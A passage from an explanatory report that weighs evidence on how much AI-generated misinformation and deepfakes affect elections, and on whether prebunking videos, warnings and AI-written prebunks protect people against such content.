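### How far the two sides disagree about AI

Roozenbeek has not said whether AI increases the amount of misinformation people see. His research on fake accounts supports the sceptics' point that manipulation was already cheap, but operators can use these accounts to push messages to people who didn't seek them out.

Roozenbeek seems to differ most from Simon and Altay on persuasion. He said in December 2025 that bots were becoming more persuasive, while they stress that mass persuasion rarely works. Both claims can be true, because bots can become more persuasive and still change very few votes. Roozenbeek gave no figure for the size of the effect, so it is unclear whether he thinks it is larger than they do.

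He also complained in the *Science* feature that most studies show people a series of headlines and ask whether they believe each one, which is so unlike real life that "it's like they are two different worlds". He was talking about misinformation research in general, but the same objection would apply, with somewhat less force, to the chatbot experiments.

Roozenbeek said that bots can now tailor messages to other accounts. Simon and Altay agree that the technology allows this, but doubt that tailored messages persuade people better than a good general message. Roozenbeek has not said whether they do. The seven-roles review lists microtargeted influence as a threat but does not estimate its effect.

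### What experts think

Surveys of experts show widespread concern, but the answers depend on the experts and the question. Simon and Altay cite a large survey in which 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information, and 79% about the manipulation of public opinion. AI researchers are well placed to judge what models can write, but they have no special knowledge of how voters respond to it. People can also be extremely concerned about something they think unlikely, so these figures don't show how likely the researchers think the harms are.

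Altay and others surveyed 150 misinformation researchers in 2023. The researchers saw partisanship and identity as key reasons people believe and share misinformation, and thought lack of access to reliable information played a negligible part. Their view supports the sceptics' argument about demand. But they often disagreed about what counts as misinformation. More than half counted clickbait headlines, which would make the problem much larger than the 0.15% figure suggests.

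### What recent elections can settle

The 2024 elections count against the most dramatic forecasts. Jordi Calvet-Bademunt of The Future of Free Speech, a research group, recalls that Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, had compared deepfakes of politicians to an atomic bomb. The actual incidents were much smaller. Up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. Trump circulated an AI-generated image of Taylor Swift endorsing him, which she publicly corrected. The Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had changed the results of elections in countries including Britain and France.

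Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, both at Harvard, reached a similar conclusion. In *Researchers Find Some Worry, Some Hope for AI in Democracy* (Schneier on Security, 2024), Schneier says deepfakes do not seem to have decided any election the two know of. According to Kotran, Harvard's Ash Center had still found no standout case in the American midterms by late October 2026. That was before the last days of the campaign, when a fake would be hardest to correct in time.

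Deciding an election is a demanding standard, however. An operation that moved half a percent of voters could matter in a close race, but analysts would struggle to separate its effect from other influences because they cannot rerun the election without AI. The known cases are also unrepresentative, since the most successful fakes and bots may go unnoticed. Researchers are less able to look for them now because X ended their free access to its data in early 2023 and Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle during the 2024 election year.

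An average effect near zero can also hide serious harm to a few people. Nyhan gives the example of Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory that Democrats were holding children in the basement of a Washington pizza restaurant. Millions of people came across it, and a survey of them could easily have missed the one who went to the restaurant with a rifle and fired three shots.

Generative AI can do damage even when no one makes a deepfake. Once people know that AI can fake anything, a politician can dismiss genuine evidence as fake, a benefit researchers call the "liar's dividend". During the 2024 campaign, a viral claim held that Kamala Harris had faked photographs of a crowd at one of her events, although thousands of people had seen the crowd (Atlantic Council, 2024). Simon, Altay and Mercier reply that this tactic doesn't depend on AI, since Trump questioned the authenticity of the *Access Hollywood*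 tape years before ChatGPT.

Warnings about AI may contribute to this kind of harm, which a count of deepfakes would miss. At an Ash Center event, the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily argued that "AI panic is itself a democracy problem". He said that deepfakes are rare, but that heavy media coverage of them can lead people to distrust authentic content.

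## Whether prebunking works on AI-generated content

Roozenbeek developed his prebunking games and videos before ChatGPT existed, and he and his colleagues tested the videos on posts they had written themselves. Whether the training also protects people against AI-generated content depends on what it teaches them to notice.

### The argument for carry-over

In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) chose to teach people about the techniques used in misinformation because different pieces of misinformation tend to share them, and because it is often hard to establish what counts as a fact, especially in politics. The University of Bristol, which took part in the research, said the training helps people spot falsehoods "regardless of subject matter".

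Prebunking that teaches readers to recognise manipulation techniques should apply "regardless of author". A post that blames immigrants for every crime in a town is scapegoating whether a person or a language model wrote it, so a reader who has learned to recognise scapegoating doesn't need to know which.

Roozenbeek does not appear to have argued that prebunking carries over to AI-generated content. The 2022 paper doesn't discuss such content. In the Falling Walls interview, he mentioned possible harms of generative AI but did not say that prebunking would reduce them. The carry-over argument is an inference from his research, and writers should not attribute it to him.

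One practical point in the argument's favour is that technique training works even when AI text isn't labelled. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Eroding the Truth-Default*, collected 918 judgements of news items from 154 people, who on average could not tell AI-written text from human-written text. A warning about AI text is of little use to readers who can't recognise it, unless it is labelled, and people running an influence operation won't label their own posts.

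The argument is weaker where it assumes that AI misinformation uses the techniques people have learned to spot. An operator can ask a model for calm, well-organised prose full of invented evidence. For one experiment in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT fabricate arguments for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. One argument cited an invented professor, Michael Roberts, whose equally invented research had supposedly found that tax incentives raised innovation and patent filings by 30%. Technique training can warn people about fake experts, but nothing in the text shows that Roberts is fake, so a reader would have to look him up.

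A realistic deepfake is an even harder case for prebunking. For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made a video in which a fictional local official, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, admits to taking a bribe. If the video were real, viewers could reasonably conclude that he was guilty. It contains no faulty argument for a trained viewer to catch, so she needs to know where the video came from. Training people to spot manipulation techniques might still help with deepfakes that use inflammatory language or scapegoating.

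### The 2022 video studies

Roozenbeek and his colleagues made five animated videos with Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on threats to open societies. Each video lasts about 90 seconds. It warns viewers that someone may try to manipulate them, explains one technique and illustrates it with harmless examples. According to the University of Cambridge, the video on false dichotomies uses the *Star Wars* line "Only a Sith deals in absolutes".

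In six online experiments, about 6,500 Americans watched either one of these videos or a video about freezer burn, then rated ten invented social media posts. Each post had two versions, one that used the technique and a similar one that did not, and each participant saw one version at random. The researchers measured discernment, the difference between people's ratings of manipulative posts and of neutral ones. The table shows how much each video improved discernment in the first five experiments, in standard deviations.

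| Video | Recognising the technique | Judging trustworthiness | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

An effect of 0.68 means the average person who watched the video did better than about 75% of those who did not. For an effect of 0.2, the figure is about 58%. The videos improved people's ability to name a technique much more than they changed what people said they would share. The sixth experiment repeated the test of the emotional-language video a year later and found somewhat larger effects.

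The team then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube. YouTube showed one to about 5.4 million people, and some 967,000 watched for at least 30 seconds. Within a day, YouTube asked a random 30% of these viewers a single question, in which they had to name the technique in a headline. One headline presented better education and action on street crime as the only two options. The researchers compared 11,432 answers from viewers with 11,200 from similar users who had not seen the videos.

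Viewers recognised the techniques about 5% more often. The effect was 0.09 on the team's scale, just short of the 0.10 they had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. If half of the untrained users answered correctly, an effect of this size would mean that between 54% and 55% of viewers did. Each view cost about five cents. The gain is small, but the test is valuable because the video ran as an ordinary skippable advertisement and people answered a median of 18 hours later. The study did not follow them beyond a day and could not measure whether they shared less misinformation.

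YouTube allowed only one question per person, and the researchers used only headlines that contained a manipulation technique. Someone who had just watched a video about emotional language might have picked "emotional language" for any headline. The YouTube test can't rule this out, though the online experiments, which included neutral posts, make it less likely that this explains the whole effect.

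### Better judgement or more suspicion

Persily's worry that alarm about deepfakes makes people distrust real content applies to prebunking too. Prebunking could help people tell misleading from reliable content, or just make them suspicious of everything.

Suppose that before training, people flag 60% of misleading items and 30% of reliable ones as misleading. After training, they flag 70% of the misleading items. If they still flag 30% of the reliable ones, the gap has grown from 30 points to 40, and their discernment has improved. If they now flag 40% of the reliable ones, the gap is still 30 points, and they have only become more suspicious. A study that counted only the misleading items would show the same ten-point improvement in both cases.

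Signal detection theory separates the two outcomes more formally. Its usual measure of discrimination, d′, is z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate). The hit rate is the share of misleading items that people flag, the false alarm rate is the share of reliable items they flag, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. In the example, d′ starts at 0.78. It rises to 1.05 if people flag 70% of misleading items and 30% of reliable ones, but stays at 0.78 if they flag 70% and 40%.

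Extra suspicion is especially harmful when misinformation is rare. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 items are misleading. If people go from flagging 60% of the misleading items to 70%, and from flagging 30% of the reliable items to 40%, they catch ten more misleading items but wrongly reject 990 more reliable ones.

In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Tom Stafford describes how critics raised this objection to inoculation research. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed earlier trials of inoculation games, including *Bad News*. They concluded that players had become more likely to call any news item false, but no better at telling true from false. A year later, Hoes and colleagues collected new data and also found that prominent interventions against misinformation made people more sceptical in general.

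The newest published meta-analysis supports prebunking. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos improved discrimination and neither made people more suspicious overall. Van der Linden and Stephan Lewandowsky, who worked on the video studies, co-wrote the meta-analysis, but Roozenbeek did not.

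Stafford moved back towards thinking that inoculation works, but with the reservation that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group and may share a flaw, such as test items with unrealistically clear signs of being false. This matters for AI-generated content because people who learn to spot only crude manipulation would miss misleading text that a language model can write smoothly without it.

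Recognising manipulation also differs from recognising falsehood, since the manipulative posts in Roozenbeek's experiments were not always false and false posts need not be manipulative. Pennycook and colleagues (2024), whose paper appears in CORDIS's *Social media for democracy*, found that inoculation improved people's ability to judge accuracy only when combined with a prompt to think about accuracy. Beth Goldberg and Lewandowsky, who co-authored the video studies with Roozenbeek, also worked on that paper.

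### Tests on AI-generated content

Researchers do not appear to have run a trial of technique-based inoculation against text from a recent language model. They have instead tested warnings about AI as a source, labels on individual videos, and corrections. Poor results for these measures are not evidence against technique-based inoculation, because it teaches a different skill.

Spearing and colleagues tested source-based inoculation in two experiments with a total of 1,223 Americans. Emily Spearing co-wrote the seven-roles review with Roozenbeek, but he was not involved in these experiments. Participants read a misleading ChatGPT-written article on trickle-down economics, credited to either ChatGPT or a human, "Alex Kennedy". Some first read a passage explaining that AI text can reflect human biases and contain invented facts. All participants then rated statements such as "lower taxes for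 high earners would benefit society as a whole".

The article influenced readers about equally under either byline. In both experiments, the warning lowered their trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their answers. A reader can distrust AI in general and still find a particular argument convincing, especially if she knows too little economics to see its flaws. ChatGPT's standard disclaimer that it can make mistakes had no detectable effect.

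The second experiment added debunking. After the article, some participants read a 77-word note saying that fact-checkers had found some of its arguments misleading, along with criticisms of the theory. The debunking significantly reduced the article's influence. Only the group that received both the warning and the debunking gave answers statistically indistinguishable from those of people who had never read the misleading article.

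The effect was 0.36 standard deviations for debunking and 0.25 for the warning, but the difference was not significant, so the results don't establish that debunking works better than source-based inoculation. With about 100 people per group, the experiment could easily miss an effect of 0.25, which would take around 250 per group to detect reliably. However, there was no sign of an effect in the first experiment. The comparison was also uneven, because the debunking addressed this particular article while the warning covered AI text in general.

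A much larger body of evidence is more encouraging about warnings. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific consortium, pooled 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants, according to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*. The panel found that "preventative corrective information" was the most consistently effective countermeasure to AI-generated misinformation, while the effects of labels varied widely.

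Two of the panel's scientists, Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), explain in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* that this information consisted of brief accounts of how AI generates content, reminders that AI makes errors, and prompts to think about accuracy. This approach is closer to source-based inoculation than to the technique training in Roozenbeek's videos. The information lowered the perceived credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. The 0.25 in Spearing and colleagues' second experiment falls within that range, although they measured the article's influence on reasoning rather than its credibility.

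People may also find misinformation less credible because they have become more suspicious in general. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues showed people videos about how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation. Viewers became more likely to call online news false but no better at telling true from false, matching the 70% and 40% outcome in the example above. The videos taught people about the technology rather than about manipulation techniques.

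Researchers have mostly tested labels for deepfakes. Clark and Lewandowsky ran three experiments with 673 participants in total. In the second, 86.5% of those who saw the official's confession with no warning judged him guilty because of the video. The share was 62.5% among those given a general reminder that deepfakes exist, and 47.1% among those warned that this particular video was a deepfake. Among people who saw a version with the confession drowned out by noise, it was 10.4%.

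Across the three experiments, between 45% and 54% of participants who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it. The last experiment used a vegan influencer who confesses to eating meat. These figures may overstate the problem because the official and the influencer were both fictional. Participants had almost no other information about them, and some may have treated the confession as part of the story they were supposed to judge.

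The general reminder also made people less likely to believe a real version of the official's confession, without making them any more likely to think it was a deepfake. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding such reminders. Neither of their warnings was a full inoculation, since participants saw no weakened example and no refutation. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for specific warnings from an experiment with 1,250 people in Britain. Their warning reduced the influence of a deepfaked witness who accused a politician of a hit-and-run, but did not remove it.

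Some of Roozenbeek's own research uses AI-written misinformation. He helped develop the Misinformation Susceptibility Test, which asks people to sort true headlines from false ones, and its developers used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to generate false headlines. If technique training helped people reject those headlines without rejecting more of the true ones, that would be some evidence that the training carries over to AI-generated content. The evidence would be limited because the test uses single headlines selected by researchers, and GPT-2 was far weaker than current models. The 2022 video studies used the test only to measure participants' background susceptibility, not the videos' effect.

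### AI as a writer of prebunks

Language models can also write prebunks, which fits the Teacher and Playmaker roles in the review that Roozenbeek co-wrote. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, tested AI-written prebunks on 4,293 registered American voters before the 2024 election. Van der Linden was a co-author, but Roozenbeek was not. The researchers assigned each voter one of five false rumours, such as one about hacked voting systems. Some voters read a short AI-written article that refuted the rumour in advance, while others read an AI-written article about remote work. All then read an article promoting the rumour.

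Average belief in the rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32 on a scale from 0 to 10 among voters who had not read the prebunk and fell slightly, from 4.85 to 4.78, among those who had. The difference of about half a point is 0.23 standard deviations. The prebunk mostly prevented belief from rising and did little to weaken beliefs people already held. The effect on belief was smaller a week later but still significant. The prebunk also raised confidence in the national vote count by about 0.19 points, but this effect was no longer significant after a week.

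In October 2026, Washington University in St. Louis reported that AI-written prebunks work against election misinformation. The report, *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* (Savat, 2026), is not a second confirmation, because it describes the same experiment, with 4,293 voters and five rumours, that has since appeared in *Royal Society Open Science*.

The experiment didn't test protection against AI-generated content, because the misleading articles were adapted from pieces that people had written for the right-wing site Breitbart. It also tested refutations of particular rumours, not training in techniques. It does show that AI can speed up the slowest part of refuting rumours. AI-written refutations that nobody had reviewed worked about as well as those that people had checked, although experts had first refined the model's instructions over several rounds.

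The voters in the experiment had agreed to read what the researchers gave them, but a real campaign has to reach voters before the rumour does, however quickly the prebunk is written. At the five cents per view that Roozenbeek's team paid on YouTube, showing one prebunk to ten million people would cost about $500,000, and a new rumour would require another prebunk. A video about scapegoating costs as much to show, but it can be used against any rumour that relies on scapegoating.
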